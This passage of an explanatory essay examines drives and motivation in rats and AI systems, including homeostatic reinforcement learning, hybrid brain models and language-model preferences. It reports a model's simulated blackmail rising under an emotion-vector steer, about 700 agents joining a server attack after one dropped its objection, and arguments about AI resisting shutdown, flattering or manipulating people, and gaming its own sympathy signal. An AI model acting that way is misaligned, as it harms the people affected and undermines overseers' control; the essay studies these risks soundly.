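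Strawson imagines the opposite case, creatures that cannot act but would be pleased or displeased by what happened. He thinks they would have desires, and that some people with brain injuries may be like this. Smithies revises the view in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* to handle fragile desires. Someone might want to watch an unusual sport again, but lose interest once she believes she will get the chance. She would never be pleased to learn that her wish was coming true, but she enjoys imagining it, and Smithies takes that enjoyment to be the desire. Carolyn Morillo also identifies desire with pleasure, and pleasure with the release of dopamine, so on her theory a model without dopamine would have no desires.

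In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that motivated action doesn't require feeling. When hungry, even the worm *C. elegans* becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. Suri doubts that the worm feels anything like human motivation, and infers that machines could also be motivated without feeling. Strawson could accept the evidence about the worm and deny that it has a desire, so the two disagree partly about what the word means.

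Daniel McShea takes a position between Searle's and Suri's in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants are physical things, so a machine that only performs logic will never have any. In his view, a goal-directed system consists of a small part that moves within a larger field, which steers it but leaves it free to stray and return. He allows that the field could be virtual, though he suspects that a physical one works better. Drives acting on the cortex could be such a field, in which case a model of the cortex alone would lack the field that steers it.

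Behavioural tests can't settle the matter for anyone who thinks that wanting requires feeling. But they can check whether behaviour changes appropriately when needs change, as most other theories predict it will in a thirsty or hungry animal.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The most demanding test comes from a rat experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They used 12 rats and three metal levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and rats find it disgusting. Another lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed the third.

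After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been short of sodium before.

The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

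The rats had only ever found the salt water disgusting, so they couldn't have learned that it was now worth having. When the researchers later gave it to them again, they reacted as rats do to pleasant tastes. After several days with normal sodium levels, the rats were much less drawn to the lever, although they had not tasted the salt water since the day of the test.

In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. The combination of lever and sodium deficiency raised Fos by up to 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine. Fos also rose in the infralimbic cortex. Sodium deficiency without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. The groups were small, but the behavioural result is strong because the rats reversed a well-learned response on the first trial.

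### Why a model trained on healthy rats would fail

Suppose researchers train a model on these rats' brain recordings and behaviour from before the injections, then use it to predict what a sodium-deficient rat will do when the salt lever appears.

1. In every training example, the salt lever comes before a disgusting taste and the rat retreats. The model learns to predict retreat.
2. All the rats have enough sodium, so a model that ignores sodium fits the data as well as one that takes it into account.
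3. On the test day, the lever looks and sounds the same. If the model receives only the sights, sounds and history of the experiment, nothing tells it that the rat has changed.
4. It predicts retreat with confidence, and the rat approaches.

More recordings of healthy rats would only make the model more confident. A formula that Robinson and Berridge take from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* shows why. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

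$$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{V}$ is how attractive the lever is now, $r$ is the value the rat learned for it, and $\kappa$ represents the rat's current bodily state. When the rat is in the same state as during learning, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever keeps its learned value. If $r$ is −1 and sodium deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 10, the value becomes $-1 + \ln 10 \approx 1.3$. The sugar lever's attractiveness didn't change, so $\kappa$ has to apply only to cues for salt.

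Now suppose a model has to learn how much the state matters, and call that quantity $c$:

$$\tilde{V} = r + c \log \kappa$$

In healthy rats $\log \kappa$ is always 0, so models with $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ would score identically on all the training data. For the deficient rat, the model with $c = 0$ predicts a value of −1 and the model with $c = 1$ predicts 1.3.

Adding recordings from the test day might not be enough either. Activity in the infralimbic cortex or elsewhere would look unusual, but the model would have no examples linking that pattern to approach.

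To make the right prediction, the model would need a signal of the rat's sodium level, such as the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II, or recordings from the cells that respond to them. These cells are in the amygdala, the brainstem's nucleus of the solitary tract and the subfornical organ, among other places. The model would also have to store that the lever predicts salt specifically, since a model that stored only "something bad" couldn't tell this lever from one paired with a bitter taste. Finally, it would need the rule that a lack of sodium makes salt attractive. The rats seem to have this rule innately, but a model would have to learn it from data or its designers would have to build it in.

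To teach the model how sodium deficiency changes a rat's response to salt, researchers could add to its training data recordings of other deficient rats drinking salt water, with no levers involved, and then test it on the lever. A correct prediction would mean that the model had combined the lever's link to salt with the body's need for sodium. If the training data already showed deficient rats approaching the salt lever, the model could pass the test by repeating what it had seen.

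Rats themselves sometimes fail a version of the test. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats had learned actions that earned salt, but when first deprived of sodium they did not perform those actions more until they had tasted the salt in that state. But deprivation has also made rats press a lever more when the lever itself had become a distinctive cue for salt. An accurate model of a rat should reproduce the failures as well as the successes, so it can't simply give salt a higher value whenever sodium is low.

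### Making a reward worth less

Devaluation tests work in the other direction. An animal learns that a cue predicts a food, eats until it is full, and then encounters the cue again. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, ran this test on rats while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Soon after the rats were full, the cue triggered less dopamine release, even though it had not been paired with food again. This happened whether the rats had filled up on the predicted food or on something else.

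The simplest reward-learning models can't do this, because they store one value for each cue and change it only through experience. *Reward Bases* proposes storing a separate value for each type of reward and weighting it by the body's current state:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

$V_i(s)$ is how much reward of type $i$ the animal expects in situation $s$, and $m_i$ is how much that type is worth to it now. Suppose a lever predicts one unit of food and $m$ for food is 1. If a large meal lowers $m$ to 0.2, the lever's value immediately drops from 1 to 0.2. If a learner instead stored a single value and had a learning rate of 0.5, that value would fall to 0.6 after one more trial, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. *Reward Bases* reports that the version weighted by $m_i$ matches the dopamine responses of rats that had filled up on one of two rewards.

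Devaluation should be easier than the salt test for a model trained on recordings, because many animals get full during ordinary sessions. But the model might learn only a general hunger variable. A rat that has eaten a lot of one food may still want another, while such a model would predict less interest in both. The training data would need to include animals that were full of one food but still wanted another, and the test should use a pair of foods for which the training data had no such example.

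Salt is a harder case because its value changes sign as well as size. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired below their baseline rate. In sodium-deficient rats, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had. The researchers knew of no other food that could be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a standard reward learner can reproduce the interaction between taste and sodium need if it also tracks how far the body is from its target.

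### Preferences in language models

Language models are a useful comparison because they learn from human text and have no drive system. Their training data also cover many more bodily states than neural recordings do, since people have written about starvation, pregnancy, addiction and salt cravings. A language model could therefore predict correctly that a person short of sodium would want salt, which a model trained on healthy rats could not. But it would be drawing on knowledge of people's needs, because it has no need for sodium itself. The salt test can show whether a model has learned how a need changes behaviour, but passing it doesn't mean that the model has the need.

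Language models express consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models are more decisive when choosing between two outcomes and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scoring each outcome with a single number also predicts larger models' choices more accurately.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences act as incentives. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated text from Chinese. The prompt told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Each model did the same task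 twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prompts.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
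| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models did no better work even when they could save 1,000 lives than in a contest with nothing at stake. The encouragement results show that the models could have written better, and the harmful-outcome results suggest that they did not simply ignore the promised consequences. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not change the result.

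People with basal ganglia damage showed a similar pattern in the grip test, where they squeezed as hard as they were told to but no harder for more money. The resemblance is only in behaviour, and the causes may have nothing in common. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and they caution that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they did not try. They also cite work in which models' preferences did match the advice the models gave about donations and what they refused to do.

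*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games, where the preferences that models stated when asked directly did not consistently account for how they played. Fitting preferences and decision errors together from the models' play gave better predictions, and the results from one game helped to predict play in others. The models therefore have stable tendencies, but asking them what they prefer is an unreliable way to measure those tendencies.

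None of these experiments varied a need. A fixed ranking of outcomes, however consistent, has no equivalent of getting thirsty.

### Emotion-like representations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026) looked for emotions inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that represents that emotion.

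The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, the response depended on whether the dose was safe or dangerous. The vectors also affected the model's choices. The team had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and scored each activity the way chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The opposite change reduced it to zero.

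This is good evidence that the representations cause behaviour and don't merely describe emotional text. Sofroniew and colleagues call them functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything. They also describe several differences from human emotion. The model uses the same vectors for its own replies, for the user and for fictional characters. The vectors seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Brains sustain such states partly through neuromodulators, while a language model can look back at earlier text. The team expects models to have learned concepts of hunger and fatigue too, but a hunger concept that becomes active when the text makes it relevant would not grow over hours without food.

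Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they find no such coordinated change in Claude. They would accept that an artificial system has emotions, whatever it is made of, if its emotion-like states produced lasting changes in several processes at once.

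Their objection is fair about persistence but weaker about attention. It rests mainly on the fact that the network performs a fixed sequence of computations. But a language model recalculates how much weight to give each earlier word as it goes, and an emotion vector could alter those weights. Researchers could measure whether it does.

A model trained on neural recordings might meet this standard more easily than a language model. In Allen's mice, thirst changed how much of the brain responded to a smell, and the change lasted until the mice had drunk enough. A model that accurately predicted those recordings would have to reproduce this change, but something else would still have to make the model thirsty.

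## Joining a learned cortical model to specified drive modules

Researchers could add a thirst drive to a model trained to predict cortical activity by attaching a drive module, a hand-written component that computes a need and passes it to the learned model. A learned cortical model with one or more drive modules attached is a hybrid brain model.

### The parts of a hybrid

Suppose researchers add a simulated body and a drive module to a model of a mouse's cortex. The body's water level falls over time, and the drive module converts that level into a degree of thirst, which it sends to the cortical model. The cortical model should then respond to a water odour as a thirsty mouse's cortex would. A decoder uses the model's predicted motor activity to move a simulated tongue. Drinking raises the water level, and a teaching signal strengthens whatever led to the drink.

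| Part | What it does | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Body variable | Holds a water level that falls with time and rises with drinking | Simulators of glucose and insulin, and simple stores of food or water in simulated agents |
| Drive module | Computes thirst from the water level | Equations that simulated agents already use |
| Signal into the cortical model | Changes how the cortex responds to smells and sights | Inputs for running speed and pupil size, but none for a need |
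| Teaching signal | Strengthens the behaviour that led to water | Reward learning in simulated agents. Most recording-trained models stop learning once training ends |
| Action | Turns predicted activity into movement that reaches the water | Decoders for licking and running, and simulated bodies that move |

Joining all five parts to a model fitted to recordings is still only a proposal.

The teaching signal has to arrive soon after the mouse drinks. A module that monitored only the blood would reward the mouse for whatever it was doing 15 minutes later. The module could instead predict rehydration from swallowed water, as real mice do, before the gut absorbs it.

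Researchers also have to choose which weights the teaching signal changes. If it changes the cortical model's own weights, the model may gradually stop resembling the animal it was fitted to. They can instead freeze the cortical model and train only a small controller that takes input from it, roughly as the striatum takes input from the cortex. The hybrid could then learn new habits but not new concepts.

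### Reward as a fall in drive

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the state of the body instead. They describe the body with a list of variables, such as temperature and glucose level, each with its own set point. The drive is the body's distance from those set points:

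$$D(H_t) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| h_i^{*} - h_{i,t} \right|^{n} \right)^{1/m}$$

$H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$, and $h_i^{*}$ is its set point. The free parameters $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If something the animal consumes changes the body by $K_t$, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

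$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

For a single variable, setting $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ makes the drive equal to the squared deficit. Suppose each sip of water moves the body by 2 units:

| Deficit before the sip | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same sip is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and slightly punishing to one that has had enough, so the modeller doesn't need a separate rule for when the animal should stop drinking.

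Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. In discrete time steps, the result comes down to an identity:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} D(H_{t+1})$$

The left side is the total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The animal can't change $D(H_0)$, the drive it starts with, so it can increase this total only by keeping later drives low.

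An animal with a deficit of 6 and $\gamma = 0.9$ earns 36 if it goes straight to its set point. If it lets the deficit grow to 10 first, it loses 64 and then earns 100, which counts as 90 because it comes a step later. The total is 26. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes would earn 36, and the animal would have no reason to avoid a detour that might kill it. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

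### What the theory explains in animals

Rats work harder for larger portions, and food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Both results follow from the shape of the drive function, as does risk aversion. At a deficit of 6, a guaranteed sip of 2 units gives a reward of 20. An even chance of 4 units or nothing gives a reward of 32 half the time, for an average of 16.

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a sip that takes a thirst deficit from 2 to 0 gives a reward of 4 if the animal isn't hungry, but only about 1.7 if it also has a hunger deficit of 2. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments that found this kind of effect.

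Keramati and Gutkin's best example of anticipation comes from an older experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, their temperature dropped less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that could choose between warming up and doing nothing learned the same response, because warming up kept its temperature closer to the set point. The theory also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas a rival account treats anticipatory responses only as reflexes.

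The mice that pressed a lever to pause their thirst neurons also fit the theory, since the pause lowered their drive. But they got no water, so the relevant drive was the neurons' activity, not the state of the blood. A hybrid would need to keep these two quantities separate.

### Where it fails

In its original form, the theory has trouble explaining the rats that suddenly wanted salt. The agent learns a value for each combination of outside situation and bodily state, so a rat that has never been short of sodium has no learned value for a salt lever in that state and no reason to approach it on the first trial. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to cover how bodily state changes values that the animal has already learned. A hybrid would need this part of the theory most.

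The theory also predicts the wrong pattern of choices when two needs are equal. Suppose an animal has deficits of 6 in both food and water and takes one sip. Another sip would now give a reward of about 3, and a bite of food the same size would give about 17. An agent with no penalty for switching should therefore alternate between food and water. Richman's mice, which were both hungry and thirsty, made long runs of the same choice instead. Adding a switching penalty might fix this, but the modeller would have to specify that too.

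Dopamine doesn't simply track a fall in drive either, since Augustine's mice released it when they drank but not when dilute fluid reached the gut. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste and other sensations in the mouth, which could explain this result. The same idea could explain overeating, since a tasty food can make the brain overestimate its benefit. It is harder to explain why activating the neurons that quench thirst released no dopamine.

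Some motives have no obvious set point. Animals play and explore when nothing in the body is out of balance, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* suggests adding separate rewards for novelty or surprise.

Despite these problems, people have built agents on the theory. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding over long periods, with a neural network as the learner. In other simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food. None of these agents has a cortex fitted to neural recordings.

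### Getting a need into the cortical model

A recording-trained model may have millions of internal numbers, and none of them comes labelled "thirst". A need may also shift a great many of them slightly. The simplest interface adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal variables, scaled by the strength of the need:

$$z' = z + n\,b$$

Here $z$ is the list of internal variables when the animal is sated, $n$ is thirst on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the pattern that full thirst adds. The drive module supplies $n$, and the researchers have to find $b$.

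Researchers could estimate $b$ by using light to activate the thirst neurons of a mouse that has drunk its fill. They would record the cortex with the light off and on, run both recordings through the model, and take the average difference in the model's variables as $b$. If one variable averages 0.2 with the light off and 0.8 with it on, its entry in $b$ is 0.6, and half-strength thirst adds 0.3. Comparing the start and end of ordinary sessions would give a poor estimate, because fatigue and probe drift change along with thirst.

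Anthropic's researchers found their emotion vectors in a similar way, but they could ask the language model for stories about each emotion. Mice can't label their own states, so the labels have to come from experiments.

A thirst module would probably have to send the cortical model at least two signals, one for the activity of the thirst neurons and one for how much water the animal has taken in. When Allen and colleagues activated the thirst neurons of sated mice, activity in the orbital cortex resembled that of thirsty mice, but activity in the prelimbic cortex still resembled that of sated mice.

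AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, go nearly silent when food appears, but mice keep eating because of the neurons' earlier activity. A hunger module should therefore send the cortical model something like a running total of their activity that fades over tens of minutes, rather than their current firing rate.

Drives seem to change how strongly the cortex responds to particular stimuli, such as the smell of water. Adding a pattern also fails to capture this effect, because it assumes that a drive shifts the cortex by the same amount whatever the animal is doing. A slow network that rescales the cortical model's connections, like the one Costacurta and colleagues built, could reproduce the effect better, but it would need more data to fit.

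Researchers can't switch on a healthy person's hunger neurons with light, but they can change appetite with drugs instead. However, tirzepatide barely changed the brain's responses to pictures of food. An estimate of $b$ from those scans would be close to zero, and a hybrid model that used it would hardly respond to hunger.

### Recognising a friend

Some drive modules also need information from the cortical model. A thirst module can read the simulated water level, but a module for the need for company has to detect when company has arrived. Mice sense company through touch, and a programmer could perhaps imitate that with a simple detector. But people can also feel less lonely after a phone call or a letter from a friend. The cortex learns the concept "friend", and the neurons that represent it differ from one person to the next. Marblestone, in Asterisk, calls this a version of the symbol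 grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the difficulty of connecting abstract symbols to the things they stand for.

Byrnes's Thought Assessors are a proposed solution in the brain, and a hybrid could copy the idea. Researchers would record the cortex together with the neurons that signal isolation, in mice that sometimes have company, and train a predictor:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot z, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - \hat{s})\,z$$

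Here $s$ is the measured activity of the isolation neurons, $\hat{s}$ is its prediction from the cortical model's variables $z$, $w$ denotes the weights, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After training, $\hat{s}$ could stand in for the isolation neurons, which the hybrid lacks, so the module would respond to a learned concept that it does not contain.

A predictor like this can learn the wrong cue. If the cage door always opens just before a companion arrives, the sound of the door may predict the neurons' activity as well as the companion does. To check for this, researchers would have to open the door without letting a companion in, and test the predictor with strangers and with animals that were not in its training data.

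Simple detectors can get such learning started. Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that began with only an innate sensitivity to one object making another move. Hands usually cause the movement, so these events taught the model to recognise hands. People tend to look toward hands, so with the help of a face detector the model could then learn to judge where someone was looking, a much more abstract concept than anything it started with.

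In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways an AI system could acquire concepts of human emotions. The system could have human-like emotions itself and learn to recognise them in others. It could learn about emotions by watching people, after which programmers would find the relevant concepts inside it and label them. Or programmers could write the concepts by hand. Byrnes leans toward the second and suspects that the third makes little sense, because a list of emotions is easy to write but the system would still have to learn how each one relates to faces, voices and situations.

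He also describes a dilemma about how long to keep training such labels. If the signal that supplies them keeps updating the system indefinitely, the system will eventually reach situations in which the signal no longer measures what its designers intended. If the updates stop, the system's understanding of the world keeps changing and the old labels gradually lose their meaning. A hybrid with a frozen cortical model would largely avoid this dilemma because its concepts don't change, but it also couldn't learn that a new person had become a friend.

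### Wiring maps of the hypothalamus

A map of the connections between the hypothalamus and the rest of the brain would show which areas receive direct input from thirst neurons, so researchers could set many entries of $b$ to zero or close to it. It would also show where the cortex and striatum send signals back, which is where to look for Thought Assessors. Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's theory without a more unified map would be "something of a fishing expedition". He expects the mapping to take large new projects and more than a few years.

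Wiring data alone omit neuropeptide signals, including those of the hunger neurons, and do not specify how much a connection matters when an animal is hungry. Given the diversity of cell types that Chen and Macosko describe, a modeller who wrote good modules for hunger and thirst would still have most of the drive system left to model.

### Proposals from 2026

Park and colleagues want models that can both predict and behave. They note that most large models of neural data are built to decode behaviour from brain activity or to classify diagnoses, and that few could generate an animal's behaviour when connected to a body. Large black-box networks are easy to train at scale, so Park and colleagues would use them to teach models that are harder to train but easier to understand, with parts that correspond to brain regions, cell types and neuromodulatory systems. Training would combine open-loop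 training, in which the model predicts what comes next from real recordings, with closed-loop training, in which its outputs affect its later inputs. The closed-loop training should make the model less fragile when it controls a body.

In this approach the drives don't have to be written by hand. The paper cites work that inferred both a system's dynamics and its goals from partial observations of its behaviour. In principle, researchers could estimate an animal's set points and the shape of its drive function from how it behaves when hungry, thirsty or cold. But they could only estimate drives that varied in the data, so this approach would also fail the salt test if all the rats had enough sodium.

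Wang would start with anatomy. Researchers often match the layers of an artificial vision network to brain areas by comparing their activity, but he points out that in one such comparison the match correlated only modestly with the real order of cortical areas (about 0.6). In a model built from a wiring diagram, each part is already a named area, which would make it easier to connect a drive module's hypothalamic signals to the right places.

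His examples also suggest how a drive signal might act. One trained network has to match cards by shape or colour, depending on a hidden rule. Its "prefrontal" part sends the current rule to two types of inhibitory cell in the part that handles the cards, and these cells let one feature through and block the other. When the researchers switched off one of the types, the network performed at chance. A hunger signal could plausibly use the same mechanism to let food cues through, though Wang doesn't propose this. The combined approach has barely begun, and its first result is a network that follows the wiring of a macaque's cortex and performs a working memory task.

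### The case for leaving drives out

Engineers building a hybrid would have to choose which drives to include. Including none might seem safest, because a system that wants nothing has no reason to resist its operators, however much it knows. Bodily drives look especially unnecessary. A robot that just wants to finish its job will charge its battery anyway, and making it value a charged battery for its own sake might lead it to put charging ahead of its instructions.

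Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks AI developers should learn from drives. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), he points out that in biological brains a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. His example of what happens without such control is the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but dropped the objection and went back to work when another agent urged it on. Under Zador's definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes its behaviour, so the agents knew but didn't care.

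The incident shows that a capable system can know right from wrong without that knowledge controlling its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about systems with no drives at all, because the agents were pursuing a task. A purely predictive brain model that isn't connected to a task or a body would have less opportunity to do harm. The risk rises when someone connects it. If the designers haven't supplied any concern for other people, its behaviour then depends on the task and on whatever the cortical model learned from its source.

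*AGI Needs Hunger* argues that current AI systems have no internal pressure to persist, adapt or care, and that general intelligence will need an equivalent of the body's need for energy. A safety-minded designer might prefer to leave that pressure out, because a system under pressure to persist has a reason to avoid being shut down.

### Which social drives to copy

Byrnes would leave out most bodily drives and concentrate on the social ones. Because he traces every human motive, compassion included, to the steering subsystem, he warns in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that a brain-like AI with the wrong reward function would be callously indifferent to people. In his *Notes*, he describes four innate social rewards and would keep two:

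| Reward | What it makes a person want | Byrnes's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Friends to be happy and not suffer | Include |
| Approval | Friends and admired people to think well of them | Include |
| Schadenfreude | Enemies to suffer | Leave out |
| Provocation | To pick fights with enemies | Leave out |

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tests the first one on a small scale. Its simulated agents earn reward by keeping their own bodies near a set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own state. The agents helped each other only in the second condition. The environments were very simple, but the result supports Zador's distinction and Byrnes's emphasis on reward.

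Even good drives can cause harm when they are too strong or act alone. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with only sympathy would pursue human pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. A drive for approval counteracts this, because it leads people to take pride in honesty and to respect what others want. But an AI that mainly sought approval might flatter people or manipulate them into admiring it. He argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must be useful without overriding everything else, but admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

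Byrnes has two further worries that would apply to a hybrid. People seem to recognise other people through innate cues such as faces and voices, so a copied drive might leave some people out or extend protection to teddy bears. Human honesty may also depend partly on the chance of getting caught, which would be smaller for a system much more capable than the people around it. He thinks pride in one's honesty can survive without a risk of getting caught, but only under certain conditions.

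Byrnes's argument depends on his view of future AI. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) restates his belief that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is different from language models and more powerful. Marblestone grants that if language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. But he thinks any brain-like AI would need at least a simple steering subsystem, and that the hard part is designing one that produces prosocial motives. Wang instead expects the lessons for safety to come from how the prefrontal cortex controls thought and action.

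The choice of drives also affects a hybrid less than it would an AI trained from nothing, because the cortical model comes from a particular person or animal and may already contain habits of kindness and old grudges. Leaving spite out of the drive module would not erase the grudges. If the teaching signal is allowed to change the learned values, a module without sympathy could erode the kindness.

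### Specifying a drive wrongly

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* argues that engineers can copy only the computations that help with safety, without having to "import brains wholesale." It also concedes that neuroscientists know little about how brains balance competing rewards, which is what a designer of several drive modules would most need to know.

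A small error in a drive's target can turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose a body is healthy at a water level of 10, but the designer sets the target at 12. If reward is the drop in squared deficit, a sip of 2 units at a level of 10 should give a reward of −4. The module gives +4 instead, so the simulated animal drinks too much every time.

The designer would notice this quickly, because the water level is easy to measure and physiologists know roughly what it should be. Sympathy has no comparable measurement, so the module would have to rely on a learned estimate of how other people feel, and changing that estimate might be easier for the system than helping anyone. People sometimes do something similar when they look away from suffering that distresses them. The social drives that Byrnes most wants to include are therefore harder to specify and check than the bodily ones.
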